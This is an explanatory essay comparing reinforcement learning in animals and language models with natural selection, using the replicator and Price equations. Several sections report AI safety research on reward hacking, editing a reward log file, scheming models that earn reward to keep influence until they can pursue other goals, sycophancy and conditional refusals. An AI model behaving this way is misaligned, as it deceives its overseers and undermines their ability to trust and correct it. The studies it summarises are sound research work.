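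Borgstede's 2025 paper returns to individual responses and treats them as parents to different degrees. Recent responses count for more than old ones, and each response contributes to later behaviour in proportion to the reinforcement that followed it. In the rat's case, the 30-gram press would then be the only parent, and the whole change would be selection. This is a reasonable way to describe reinforcement, but the conclusion that the whole change is selection follows from how the responses are weighted. The paper also treats evaporation as a genuine selection process, because the fastest particles are the most likely to leave a liquid. If evaporation counts as selection, the fact that conditioning fits the equation is weak evidence that it resembles evolution.

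### A simple learning rule and the replicator equation

A closer mathematical link starts from a rule for learning. In one simple version, known as Cross learning, an animal has a probability *x* of doing each thing it can do. When an action brings a payoff *u* between 0 and 1, its probability rises by

*αu*(1 − *x*)

where *α* is a learning rate, and the probabilities of all other actions shrink by the fraction *αu*.

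Suppose a rat is equally likely to press either of two levers, the left lever pays 0.8 and the right 0.4, and *α* is 0.1. If the rat presses the left lever, the probability of left rises by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04. If it presses the right lever, the probability of left falls by 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02. These are equally likely, so on average the probability of left rises by 0.01. In general, the expected change for an action is

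*αx*(*u* − *ū*)

where *ū* is the average payoff of all the actions, weighted by their probabilities.

Without *α*, this is the replicator equation, which biologists use to model how competing types grow. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) summarizes it as growing whatever is above average. If two equally common strains of bacteria grow at rates of 0.8 and 0.4 an hour, the faster strain's share at first rises by 0.1 an hour. In six minutes it rises by about 0.01, as much as the left lever is expected to gain in one step.

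Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, proved that the match becomes exact in the limit of many tiny steps. They studied games, in which each player's payoffs depend on what the others do. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) states the result for two players using Cross learning. As *α* approaches zero, the learners' probabilities follow the same path as the shares of strategies in two evolving populations. In a working version of their paper, Börgers and Sarin add that this holds for their broader family of learning rules only under certain conditions. Otherwise, a second effect, which they call probability matching, also affects learning.

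If we count actions as the members of the population, the whole expected change in Cross learning falls in the selection term of the Price equation, as it did for a model's possible answers. But the proof does not show that actions have offspring. Two processes can follow the same path for different reasons, as was also true of the proofs about gradients.

The rule is also useful when the learning rate is above zero, where the match is not exact and chance affects the outcome. Suppose an animal can press with its left or right paw, and both always bring the same amount of food. The expected change in each paw's probability is then zero, but every rewarded press still makes the paw that was used a little more probable. These random steps eventually bring one paw's probability close to 1, much as genetic drift can spread a neutral gene through a small population. A Cross learner could therefore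 end up using its left paw almost every time even though both paws were equally rewarded, and this habit would be noise in Buss and colleagues' sense.

In Cross learning, a simple model of reinforcement, an action whose probability has reached zero cannot come back. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) notes that with two actions, a Cross learner's policy stops changing once one action has probability 1 and the other 0. The replicator equation has the same property, since a type with no members can't grow. Real animals differ from both models because they can resume an action they had stopped performing.

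### Responses that return after extinction

When pressing no longer brings food, the rat gradually stops. Psychologists call this extinction, and Catania takes the word almost literally, writing that unsuccessful responses "become extinct". Unlike extinct species, however, extinguished responses often return. In spontaneous recovery, a rat that has stopped pressing starts again when the experimenter puts it back in the same box after a rest, even though pressing has brought no more food. In renewal, the rat learns to press in one box, stops pressing in a different-looking one, and presses again when it goes back to the first.

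The formal models have trouble even with the first part of this, the decline in pressing.

| Model | What happens when pressing stops bringing food? | What happens after a rest in the same box? |
|---|---|---|
| McDowell's population | With parents picked at random, mutation gradually makes presses rarer | Nothing favours presses, so they don't recover |
| Cross learning | Pressing declines only if other actions still pay | The probability stays where it was |
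| Borgstede and Eggert's law | Pressing no longer covaries with food, so other rewards or *δ* must explain the decline | Only *δ* could explain a recovery |

Herrnstein's assumption that other activities earn some reinforcement helps the last two models, because sniffing and grooming can displace pressing if they are still slightly reinforced. But none of the three models explains why pressing returns after a rest.

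A rat that returns to the first box after extinction may start pressing within minutes, before any press has brought food. The tendency to press must therefore have survived in some stronger form than the rat's recent behaviour showed. A resistant strain can also come back after it has become rare, but the resistant cells in the flask became the majority only because repeated doses of antibiotic killed their competitors. Perhaps a few presses survive extinction and multiply in the same way, but that would not explain why the rat resumes pressing before it is reinforced.

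The usual explanation is that extinction adds new learning that suppresses the response, rather than erasing what the rat learned before. The new learning depends more than the original on the time and place in which it happened. A biological parallel is a plant species that has disappeared from a meadow while its seeds remain in the soil. Someone who counted only the plants above ground would wrongly conclude that the species was gone.

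Renewal is fairly easy to reconcile with selection. If a rat has a separate pool of behaviour for each box, nothing selected against pressing in the first box, because pressing never failed there. Spontaneous recovery is harder to reconcile, because pressing did fail in the box where it returns. A selectionist could say that the passage of time changes the situation, or that the rat stores old responses where recent consequences don't affect them. But if the rat stores responses it isn't currently producing, the frequency of a response no longer measures how well it has survived.

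Both effects count against treating extinction as the elimination of a variant, but they don't show that reinforcement failed to select pressing. A rat that presses again in the first box does so because food once followed its presses, so by Sober's definition pressing could still be an adaptation for getting food, even while it brings none. It would not be an adaptation by Reeve and Sherman's definition, which depends only on present success.

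## Reinforcement learning as selection among a model's outputs

Unlike a rat's chance of pressing a lever, the probability that a language model will give a particular answer can be calculated directly, by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's words. If the possible answers to a question are treated as a population, with each answer's probability as its share, an engineer can work out exactly how a reward changes those shares. Börgers and Sarin proved that simple learners can follow the replicator equation, under which each type's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. Whether a language model does the same depends on how training converts rewards into changes in probability.

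### The update when each answer has its own score

Suppose a model can give only a few answers and has a separate adjustable score, *y*, for each. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*p* = e^*y* / Σe^*y*

The policy gradient changes the scores in the direction that most increases the average reward, *r̄* = Σ*pr*. To find the slope for one answer, raise its score by a tiny amount *h*. Its probability rises by *hp*(1 − *p*), and the probability of every other answer falls by *hp* times that answer's own probability. Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives *hp*(*r* − *r̄*). With a learning rate of *α*, the update is therefore

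Δ*y* = *αp*(*r* − *r̄*)

An answer's score rises if its reward is above average, and the rise is proportional to how common the answer already is. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) derive the same rule in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* and note that it closely resembles the replicator equation but doesn't quite match it.

The natural policy gradient does match it. This method measures the size of a step by how far the probabilities move, using the Fisher–Rao length, whereas the ordinary gradient measures how far the scores move. In matrix form, the ordinary gradient is the list of rewards multiplied by a matrix that depends only on the probabilities. The natural gradient undoes that multiplication, which leaves the rewards themselves:

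Δ*y* = *αr*

An output's probability grows only if its score rises faster than the probability-weighted average score. Here that average rises by *αr̄*, so for small steps each probability changes by the fraction *α*(*r* − *r̄*), which matches the replicator equation.

The match also holds for large steps. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the rule for a whole step, which multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of the action's value and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) identifies this rule as the standard replicator equation for separate generations. A strain of bacteria that grows at a rate *r* for a time *α* likewise multiplies by e^(*αr*).

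### Two equally good answers

Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 0.7 and a reward of 0, while two correct answers have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 and a reward of 1 each. The average reward is 0.3. Under the ordinary gradient, the scores change at rates of 0.7 × (−0.3) = −0.21, 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The average of these rates, weighted by probability, is −0.112. Subtracting this average from each rate gives the growth rates of the probabilities.

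| Answer | Probability | Reward | Growth rate, ordinary gradient | Growth rate, replicator equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.7 | 0 | −0.098 | −0.3 |
| Correct, common | 0.2 | 1 | 0.252 | 0.7 |
| Correct, rare | 0.1 | 1 | 0.182 | 0.7 |

When two correct answers earn the same reward but one is twice as common, the common one grows by a larger percentage under the ordinary gradient. It comes up twice as often, so it is rewarded twice as often. The softmax turns a small rise in score into roughly the same percentage growth for any answer that is still fairly rare, so the answer with more rewards grows faster. Being common gives a strain of bacteria no such advantage, because a strain with twice as many cells also needs twice as many divisions to grow by the same percentage. It gives no advantage in Cross learning either. There, a reward adds a certain amount to an action's probability,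 which is a larger percentage for a rare action, and this offsets the common action's more frequent rewards.

The lead grows as training goes on. The three scores always add up to the same total, and the difference in e^(−*y*) between the two correct answers never changes. These two facts are enough to calculate the whole path for very small steps.

| Wrong answer | Correct answers, ordinary gradient | Correct answers, replicator equation |
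|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% and 10% | 20% and 10% |
| 23% | 60% and 17% | 51% and 26% |
| 7% | 80% and 13% | 62% and 31% |
| 2% | 90% and 8% | 66% and 33% |

The rarer correct answer first gains and then declines, although it earns full reward every time. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the ratio of the more common to the rarer of two equally good answers always grows, and that every answer with less than the highest reward eventually disappears. They leave open whether the rarer of the best answers also disappears, but in this example it does. As the wrong answer's score falls without limit, the sum of the two correct answers' scores must rise without limit. Only one of those two scores can rise without limit, because the difference between their values of e^(−*y*) is fixed.

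A worse answer can grow faster than a better one for a while. If the common answer earned a reward of 0.8 instead of 1, it would at first grow at a rate of 0.206, compared with 0.172 for the rare answer that earned 1. The theorem guarantees that the better answer eventually wins, but an engineer may stop training long before then.

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this kind of process "rich-get-richer" and gives it as one reason a model's state before reinforcement learning matters so much. The process also makes a model slow to change its usual outputs. If a correct answer has a probability of 0.001 and the only alternative is wrong, the correct answer's probability grows about 500 times more slowly under the ordinary gradient than under the replicator equation. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this a loss of plasticity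 introduced by the softmax. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* avoids the problem by removing the factor *p* from the update, and offers a version for neural networks.

A type can spread by selection because it is common. Some bad-tasting butterflies have bright warning patterns, and birds learn to avoid the patterns they meet often, so butterflies with rare patterns are more likely to be eaten. But biologists who saw one type rise from 20% to 90% while another fell from 10% to 8% would normally suspect that the first had some advantage besides being common. After training with an ordinary policy gradient, that inference is unreliable unless someone has also measured the rewards.

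### Answers the model never gave

Real models can't keep a separate score for each possible answer. If an answer has 100 words and the model has ten plausible choices for each, there are 10^100 possible answers. A sampled answer will almost certainly never come up again, so rewarding it can't noticeably raise its frequency. The reward instead makes the features it shares with other answers more common, because the same weights produce them all.

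Suppose a model either agrees or disagrees with the user, and disagreement has a fixed score of 0. The score for agreement is *c* + *d* on arithmetic questions and *c* + *e* on history questions. All three parameters start at 0, so the model agrees half the time on both subjects. It then agrees once on an arithmetic question and earns a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 1, the update adds 0.5 to both *c* and *d*. The probability of agreement rises from 50% to 73% on arithmetic questions, and to 62% on history questions, even though the model has not been asked any history questions.

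In general, rewarding one answer changes another's score in proportion to their overlap. We calculate the overlap by taking the slope of each answer's score with respect to every parameter, multiplying the two slopes for each parameter, and adding up the products. In the example, the overlap is 1 because only *c* affects both scores. If no answers overlapped, rewarding one would not change another's score, and the earlier calculation would apply exactly.

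Biology has nothing very close to this. The equivalent would be green beetles multiplying in a meadow without predators because green beetles in another meadow had survived. When a gene affects several traits, selection on one trait can change the others, but only through the survival or death of individuals that carry the gene. McDowell's simulated behaviours come closer, since one can become a parent because a similar one earned food.

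Barzdukas and colleagues built a model in which the overlap does harm. They wrote answers for two imaginary characters. Alice answers multiple-choice science questions correctly if the label "Distribution: A" comes first, and refuses if the label is "Distribution: B". Bob does the opposite. Each answer begins with the character's name. From 375 questions they made 1,500 examples, with every combination of character and label, and trained a model with 1 billion parameters to imitate them. It then answered as each character about half the time, whatever the label.

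The model then underwent reinforcement learning on 480 prompts with label A, with a reward only for correct answers. It began to answer as Alice every time. Its accuracy on label A rose from 40% to 63%, and its accuracy on label B fell from 40% to zero. The questions were the same under both labels, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. Training on label B instead had the reverse effect. In preliminary runs that sampled words according to their probabilities, instead of always taking the most probable word, accuracy on label A doubled from 30% to 60%. We would expect this if training had doubled Alice's share of the answers without changing the answers Alice gave.

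The same thing happened with larger models, and when questions from two different tests replaced the artificial labels. The effect was less complete when the characters differed in the language they reasoned in rather than in name. A model trained on label B always reasoned in Chinese on that label, but on label A it occasionally went back to English and answered correctly. Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately taught the model to link success on one label with refusal on the other, so the experiments show that this failure is possible but don't measure how often ordinary training produces it.

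One of their experiments also roughly tests whether being common is an advantage. This time the labels were years, and the three characters answered questions up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones. They supplied 80, 15 and 5% of the training examples. When reinforcement learning used only questions labelled 2025, the second and third characters did equally well. If they began in a ratio of 3 to 1, the replicator equation would have kept that ratio and left the second with at most 75%, but it reached 81%. This fits the ordinary gradient better, though the model may not have begun at exactly 3 to 1, and its characters shared weights.

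The refusals on label B pose a problem for several definitions of selection. In Darden and Cain's scheme, variants benefit or suffer because they interact differently with their environment. No answer to a question with label B interacted with the reward, so the change in how often those answers appeared followed from selection elsewhere, not from selection among them. We can still describe the whole change as selection if the competitors are Alice and Bob, or whatever inside the network makes it answer as one or the other.

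### Selection among patterns inside the model

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, take this second view. They treat cognitive patterns, which are computations inside a model that affect what it does, as the units of selection. For example, a robot might have a pattern that makes it reach for rubbish whenever rubbish is in front of it. A pattern is selected when it gains influence, and its influence is the extent to which the model would act differently without it. One could measure this by disabling the pattern and seeing how much the probabilities of the model's actions change.

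Reinforcement learning selects patterns through the behaviour they cause. If a robot earns a reward by reaching for rubbish, the update strengthens whatever made it reach. This is close to Hull's division between interactors and replicators, with the actions as interactors that earn the reward and the patterns as replicators that retain the resulting changes, except that the patterns do not copy themselves.

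Mallen and Shlegeris draw a diagram of causes and effects to predict which patterns will gain influence. In their example, a coding model's reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from another model. The reward determines which patterns influence the model once people start to use it. For each pattern, they ask which actions it would make more likely and how much those actions would increase its later influence.

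A pattern aimed at passing correct tests does fairly well, but it loses to one that also passes faulty tests and scores highly with the scoring model. The success of a pattern aimed at a high number in the log file that records the rewards depends on how the model raises that number. The pattern gains if the model writes better programs, because the real reward rises too, but it gains nothing if the model edits the log file, because only the logged number changes.

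Three kinds of motivation come out as equally fit in this example:

- **Seeking reward**, or something else close to the cause of selection.
- **Scheming**, in which the model pursues some other long-term goal and earns reward in order to keep its influence until it can act on that goal.
- **A patchwork** of narrower motives, each suited to some of the training tasks, which together earn the highest reward.

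All three motives can produce the same behaviour in training, so the reward does not distinguish between them, but they may lead to very different behaviour afterwards. A fitness argument therefore narrows down the possible motives without identifying the actual one.

Mallen and Shlegeris fill part of this gap with "implicit priors", a broad term for everything other than selection that makes one pattern more likely than another. The most obvious is pretraining. A simple pattern may also need fewer parameters, and a pattern that takes less reasoning may be faster. They compare the result to Bayesian updating, and the comparison fits the replicator equation well. In that equation, two equally fit types keep their original ratio, so the starting point alone explains which is more common. Under an ordinary policy gradient, the starting point matters even more.

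They also give several reasons why the selection model might fail. Behaviour that an AI never tries earns no reward, and they think many current AIs finish training without some forms of reward hacking for this reason. The order of events may matter too. If early penalties stop an AI from trying a crude hack, it may never discover a subtle version that would have earned reward. Developers also test AIs and change the training when they dislike the results, which favours patterns that pass the tests, including scheming if the tests can't detect it. An AI may misjudge its situation, so that a pattern leads to different actions from those assumed in the diagram. Patterns could also spread through a memory shared by many copies of an AI, or change as an AI reasons about its own aims. Future developers might also use large amounts of AI labour to shape motives so precisely that selection explains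 little.

The dependence on order is the most serious of these for a comparison with biology. Evolution depends on its history too, but a biologist can often ask which of the variants present at a given time did better. If each update changes which answers the model will try next, the diagram would have to include the whole of training, and Mallen and Shlegeris accept that it would then be little help. They defend the approach on the general grounds that powerful AI systems are good at bringing things about, so patterns that cause their own selection should tend to gain influence.

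### Training on varied tasks

Arguments of this kind would be more useful if someone could measure the pressures they describe. The replicator equation gives a simple measure for any trait that an answer either has or lacks. If a share *q* of the answers have the trait, that share changes at the rate

*q*(1 − *q*) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

If 20% of a model's answers mention the grader, and these earn an average reward of 0.6 while the rest average 0.5, the share of answers that mention the grader grows at a rate of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016. This product is the selection term of the Price equation, and it gives the exact rate only if the answers themselves stay the same and their shares follow the replicator equation.

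Traits inside the network need more care, because an update can change the internal activity that accompanies the same words. Soubki and colleagues dealt with this by holding each answer's trait score fixed, which removes the transmission term. They followed three internal features over 20 steps of GRPO on school mathematics. At the start, one was more active in answers that earned reward, one was less active in them, and one was unrelated to reward. These initial correlations were a guide to the direction in which selection moved the features, but the changes differed in size and course. A feature's correlation with reward can change during training, so its initial value is of limited use for forecasting.

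*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a broader framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can find and change those that favour misaligned behaviour. The researchers tested it on several models and training methods. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

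A simplified example shows why this could happen. Suppose each environment has a trick that works only there, while a general strategy, working out what the grader rewards, works in all of them. At the start, the general strategy is a thousandth as common as each trick. Every update multiplies the weight of whatever works in that environment by 1.01. After 1,000 updates in a single environment, the general strategy and that environment's trick have both grown by a factor of about 21,000, so the general strategy is still a thousandth as common. If the 1,000 updates are instead spread evenly over ten environments, each trick is strengthened by 100 of them and grows by a factor of 2.7. The general strategy is strengthened by all 1,000 and ends up nearly eight times as common as any trick.

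In this example, a strategy's growth does not depend on how common it is. Under an ordinary policy gradient, the general strategy would grow much more slowly at first, so it would need longer or more varied training to catch up. It would also gain nothing from variety if updates in one environment didn't carry over to the others.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a different toy model. The less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before reward-seeking dominates. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the required variety by about the same factor. A comment on *Physics of RL* adds that a motive may also come to dominate because it improves quickly. Thinking about reward could be a poor strategy at first and still help a model find better ones, which Mallen and Shlegeris had not allowed for.

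These predictions can be wrong, which makes them more informative than an equation that holds for every change. An experimenter could test these predictions by training copies of one model on one, ten and a hundred environments, with the same amount of computing for each copy, and counting how often each copy reasons about its grader in a new environment.

### Amplifying old strategies or building new ones

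Selection can act only on variants that exist, so we also need to know where new strategies come from. The softmax gives every answer a nonzero probability, so in that sense reinforcement learning cannot produce anything that was impossible before. In practice, a strategy that would come up once in a billion tries is effectively absent. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the related point that reward can act only on motives the model happens to try.

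A 2025 study by Yang Yue and colleagues, cited by Barzdukas and colleagues, found that reinforcement learning may mainly make a model use its existing reasoning abilities more often instead of developing new ones. Ba and colleagues' results with repeated tries also support this view.

The experiment with Alice and Bob is an extreme case of amplification. The mixture did not include a third character who answered correctly under both labels, and reinforcement learning did not create one. Such a character would have received as much reward on label A as Alice did, and would also have avoided the failure on label B. The original model already had the necessary ability, since it could answer the questions without any label. Even after training, accuracy on label A was 63%, slightly below the original model's 65%.

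In a larger version, 20 characters each answered under three of six labels. Training on labels A, D and F made the one character that answered under all three take over completely. Accuracy reached about 60% on those labels and was zero on the others. The reward could distinguish effectively among the 20 characters, but it could not favour one outside that set.

In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, by contrast, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) report that a model combines simple skills into higher-level strategies rather than only amplifying them. They studied an artificial task in which fixed rules rewrite strings of symbols. An advantage of their design is that they know exactly what the model saw in pretraining.

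With an ordinary language model, it is hard to show that a strategy is new. Suppose researchers sample 1,000 answers before training, find no trace of a strategy, and see it in half of the answers afterwards. If the strategy already had a probability of one in 10,000, they had about a 90% chance of missing it in the first sample. So training may have made an existing strategy 5,000 times more common rather than created a new one.

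The two findings are compatible if we specify what the variants are. Training can reward the steps of a solution in different tasks, and a shared network can then combine them into an answer it has never given before. Each step is an old variant that became more common, but the whole answer is new for practical purposes. Recombination similarly brings together useful mutations from two parents. The characters in Barzdukas and colleagues' experiments could not combine this way, at least within the training they received, because each name came with a fixed set of refusals.

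Selection can explain more of a behaviour if training built it than if the base model already produced it. If a base model already gave an answer 1% of the time and training raised this to 90%, the reward explains only why the answer is common. If training assembled the answer from steps rewarded separately, the rewards also help explain its form. To tell which happened, researchers would have to save checkpoints throughout training and estimate the probability of each step and of the finished answer.

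## Selected for an effect, or carried along

Elliott Sober explained his account of selection with his young son's toy, a closed cylinder containing balls and a stack of discs. Each disc has smaller holes than the one above it, so when someone shakes the toy, only the smallest balls reach the bottom. Luque (2016), in *From Toys to Games*, adds that the smallest balls are also green. The balls at the bottom are therefore green, but they got there because they were small. In Sober's terms, there was selection for small size, which made the balls fall, but only selection of green colour, which the smallest balls also had.

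Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, defends this distinction against the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Fodor had argued that when two traits always occur together, nothing in nature could make it true that selection favoured one over the other. Yet he accepted that one version of the toy, which lets round red marbles through its round holes but blocks square marbles of other colours, sorts for shape and not for colour because of how its mechanism works. Sober replied that nature has mechanisms too, and that being small can be better in a particular environment even though it is neither better nor worse in general.

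Luque objects that the toy makes selection look like a filter, whereas a type can also spread just by multiplying faster, like the faster-dividing strain of bacteria in Lewontin's broth. Sober's distinction still holds in that case. If the faster-dividing strain also happened to be yellow, there would be selection for fast division but only selection of yellowness.

### Why covariance cannot identify the cause

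Suppose the toy holds four small green balls and four large red ones, and only the small ones reach the bottom. A ball has a fitness of 2 if it reaches the bottom and 0 if it doesn't. If smallness is scored as 1 for small balls and 0 for large ones, its covariance with fitness is 0.5. Greenness has the same covariance with fitness, because all the small balls are green and all the large ones are red. Adding more balls of these two kinds would not help to separate size from colour.

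In a sieve that lets only small balls through, a small red ball and a large green one would show that size, not colour, determines which balls fall. The red ball falls and the green one stays up. Greenness still has a covariance of 0.3 with fitness because colour is correlated with size, but a regression on both traits gives colour a slope of zero. Biologists use such regressions to separate direct from indirect selection, though the method can mislead them if they have not measured the trait that affects fitness.

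A type can also be correlated with success when none of its traits contributed to that success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry describes two plant genotypes that are equally harmed by lead in the soil. By chance, more seeds of one genotype land on contaminated ground, so the other leaves more offspring. The entry counts this as a kind of drift. A chatbot's habit could become more common in the same way if it happened to appear in a few rewarded answers.

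Finding a cause requires changing one thing and holding the rest fixed. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's methods formalise this idea, and Frank notes that Otsuka and Okasha used them to interpret the Price equation causally.

### Trait hitchhiking in a simulation and in language models

Soubki and colleagues first simulated a case in which they knew the cause. They gave each of 512 prompts 16 possible answers, and a hidden quality alone determined each answer's chance of reward. They then marked some answers with an arbitrary trait. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait spread in versions where it was more common among good answers and declined in versions where it was more common among bad ones. Because the reward never depended on the trait, this is also hitchhiking by Sober's test.

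Their next experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with about half a billion parameters. It answered arithmetic questions with four options, such as (36 + 22) × 6, after a hint like "My guess is B." Only correct answers earned reward. In five versions of the experiment, the hint was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90% of the time, and a sixth had no hints. They trained the model three times on each version, using a different random seed and 100 updates each time.

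To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked 512 test questions with two different wrong hints. They recorded how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested another wrong one. A score of 0 means the hint made no difference, and 1 means the model always copied it. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. The other versions finished with scores near zero.

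The third experiment tracked internal features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base over 20 updates on school mathematics, again with three seeds. The researchers found the features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into simpler components. They followed 15 features, of which five initially correlated positively with reward, five correlated negatively and five had a correlation near zero. Those that began with a positive or negative correlation generally moved in its direction, but they levelled off after three to five updates, while accuracy kept improving.

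The researchers had trained only the layers after the one they measured, which kept each answer's score fixed. When they trained every layer, the scores could change, and the transmission term became important for some features. Its average size was 55% of the observed change for features that began with a positive correlation, but only 2% for those that began with a negative one. The change in a feature's average therefore doesn't always match the direction of selection. One feature became less active in all three runs over the first three updates, even though its selection term was about +0.10. Answers that activated it became more common, but each answer came to activate it less, which gave a transmission term of about −0.15.

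In every experiment, the Price equation closely matched the measured change.

| Experiment | Seeds | Agreement with the measured change |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated answers | 5 | Within 0.0052 at the end, with at least 64 samples per update |
| Arithmetic with hints | 3 per version | Final average within 0.033 |
| Features, later layers trained | 3 | Correlation 0.98, slope 1.02 |
| Features, all layers trained | 3 | Correlation 0.999, slope 1.08; without the first three updates, 0.90 and 0.98 |

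These figures do not show what caused the changes. The equation weights each answer by its probability after the update divided by its probability before. Suppose the share of answers that agree with the user rises from 20% to 30%. Agreeing answers then have an average weight of 1.5, and the covariance between weight and agreement is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, which equals the observed rise. The same rise would give the same covariance even if an engineer had handed out the rewards at random. The close match is useful because it shows that a few hundred samples are usually enough to do this accounting for a language model. Soubki and colleagues describe the method as accounting, not forecasting.

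### Whether following a reliable hint is a byproduct

Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if it is "not explicitly targeted by the reward function" but changes because training redistributes probability among answers. This definition is too broad. Natural selection did not explicitly target dark wings either, but they are an adaptation because they helped moths avoid being eaten. If only explicitly targeted traits counted as adaptations, almost nothing that a model learns from a reward for correct answers would qualify.

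Following a hint can help a model earn reward. On a question with four options, guessing is right 25% of the time. Copying a hint does better than guessing if the hint is right 75% of the time, no better if it is right 25% of the time, and worse if it is right 10% of the time. Copying spread in exactly the versions where it beat guessing. The comparison is rough because the model could probably do some of the arithmetic instead of guessing, but it suggests selection for following hints.

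To explain why a chatbot defers to its users, the tendency to copy seems a better choice of variant than the single answer, because the tendency affects which answer the model gives and is what training preserves from one update to the next. The paper's label can be defended if single answers are the variants. If D is correct, answering D earns the reward whether the hint was D or B, so agreeing with the hint makes no difference. Among answers, then, agreement is like the green colour and correctness is like size.

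Following wrong hints, the behavior the test measured, was never rewarded. It presumably became more common because the model had learned to follow hints without checking them. In Sober's terms, there was selection for following hints, but only selection of following wrong ones.

The paper's opening example from biology has a similar problem. Soubki and colleagues describe the male widowbird's half-metre tail as a trait that accompanies fitness without causing it. But in the experiment they cite, the biologist Malte Andersson cut tail feathers from some males and glued them to others, and the males with lengthened tails had more mating success. Mating success is not the same as the number of surviving descendants, but the result is evidence of selection for long tails.

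Their other example fits better. From 1959, the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears, spotted coats and curled tails. We know that he did not choose foxes for their ears, because we know what criterion he used.

### Retraining with the link cut

The most direct test is to train the model again with the trait's link to reward removed. The hint experiment comes close to this. Within each seed, all versions used the same questions in the same order. When hints were right 25% of the time, and so gave the model no useful information, the habit of copying them did not develop. This result is better evidence about the cause than the match with the Price equation.

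*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compares two kinds of reinforcement learning on coding tasks. One rewarded hacking (passing the tests by cheating), and the other was standard training on tasks that nobody had deliberately made hackable. The paper reports results for two models with different earlier character training, one based on assigned rules and the other on rules grounded in values.

| Model | Hacking after training that rewarded it | Hacking after standard training |
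|---|---|---|
| Assigned rules | 52% | 0.5% |
| Value-grounded rules | 13% | 6.4% |

Reward for hacking explains nearly all of it in the first model but perhaps only half in the second. Standard training also made both models lie more on a separate test, from about 18% to 25% in the first and 23% in the second, an increase that a reward for hacking can't explain.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) removed a much smaller part of a reward. Their student models wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers, and a judge model that favoured one animal scored the lists. In 17 of the 46 settings that passed an initial check, the student's preference shifted detectably towards that animal, compared with a student whose judge favoured another. Kim and Choi point out that their covariance formula doesn't show the cause, so they split the reward into a part the two judges shared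 and a part on which the judges differed, and trained on the shared part alone.

The students' outputs still changed as much overall, but the shift towards the animal disappeared in both settings. Removing the difference between the judges reduced the relative odds of the two animals' names by factors of about 1.24 (p = 0.023) and 1.18 (p = 0.031). The effects are small and each comes from eight pairs of runs, but they show that this difference was the part of the reward responsible for the shift.

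These results do not show that the preference is an adaptation. The students never named an animal in the text that the judge scored, so the judge was rewarding certain syllables and numbers, and the preference came along with them. Similarly, if a toy sorts balls by size and the smallest ones, which fall to the bottom, are all green, ending the sorting by size would also stop green balls from collecting there, even though the toy never sorted by color. To show that a trait was selected for, a test has to remove the trait's own contribution to reward while still rewarding the traits that occur with it.

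### Random rewards as a control

An engineer can remove every link between a model's traits and its reward by giving rewards at random. If a trait still changes consistently, it cannot have spread because it earned reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews a result in which random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on a mathematics test, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse with random rewards.

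One explanation is that the update rule favours whatever the model already tends to do. Many algorithms limit how much a token's probability can rise in one update, for example to 1.2 times its current value. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) explains that this limit never restrains a token with a probability of 85%, because it would be reached only at 102%, whereas a token at 2% has to stop at 2.4%. The paper also argues that the model had seen the test before. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.

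The explanation is disputed. *Checking the Checkers* cites work that found the limit's effect too small to matter, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes experiments in which random rewards did not reliably help. But if the update rule can strengthen common outputs without any useful reward, a trait that rises during ordinary training may have risen because it was already common, and its covariance with the weights would still be positive.

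Researchers can test whether a change in a trait depends on what is rewarded by comparing training with rewards for correct answers to training with random rewards. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) did this for how often a model used program code to solve logic puzzles. Rewards for correct answers made Qwen2.5-7B use code less often, while random rewards had no significant effect. The decline therefore depended on a link between reward and correctness. Avoiding code may have helped the model get answers right, or it may have accompanied some other improvement.

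### Penalising the trait alone

Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a multiple of the trait's score from the reward, though they haven't tried it. Such a penalty could reduce an adaptation as easily as a byproduct, so the trait's disappearance would not show which it was. The effect on the original reward is more informative. If the model still earns as much as before, the trait was probably not contributing. If it earns less, the trait may have been useful, or the penalty may have damaged something else that shares the trait's parameters.

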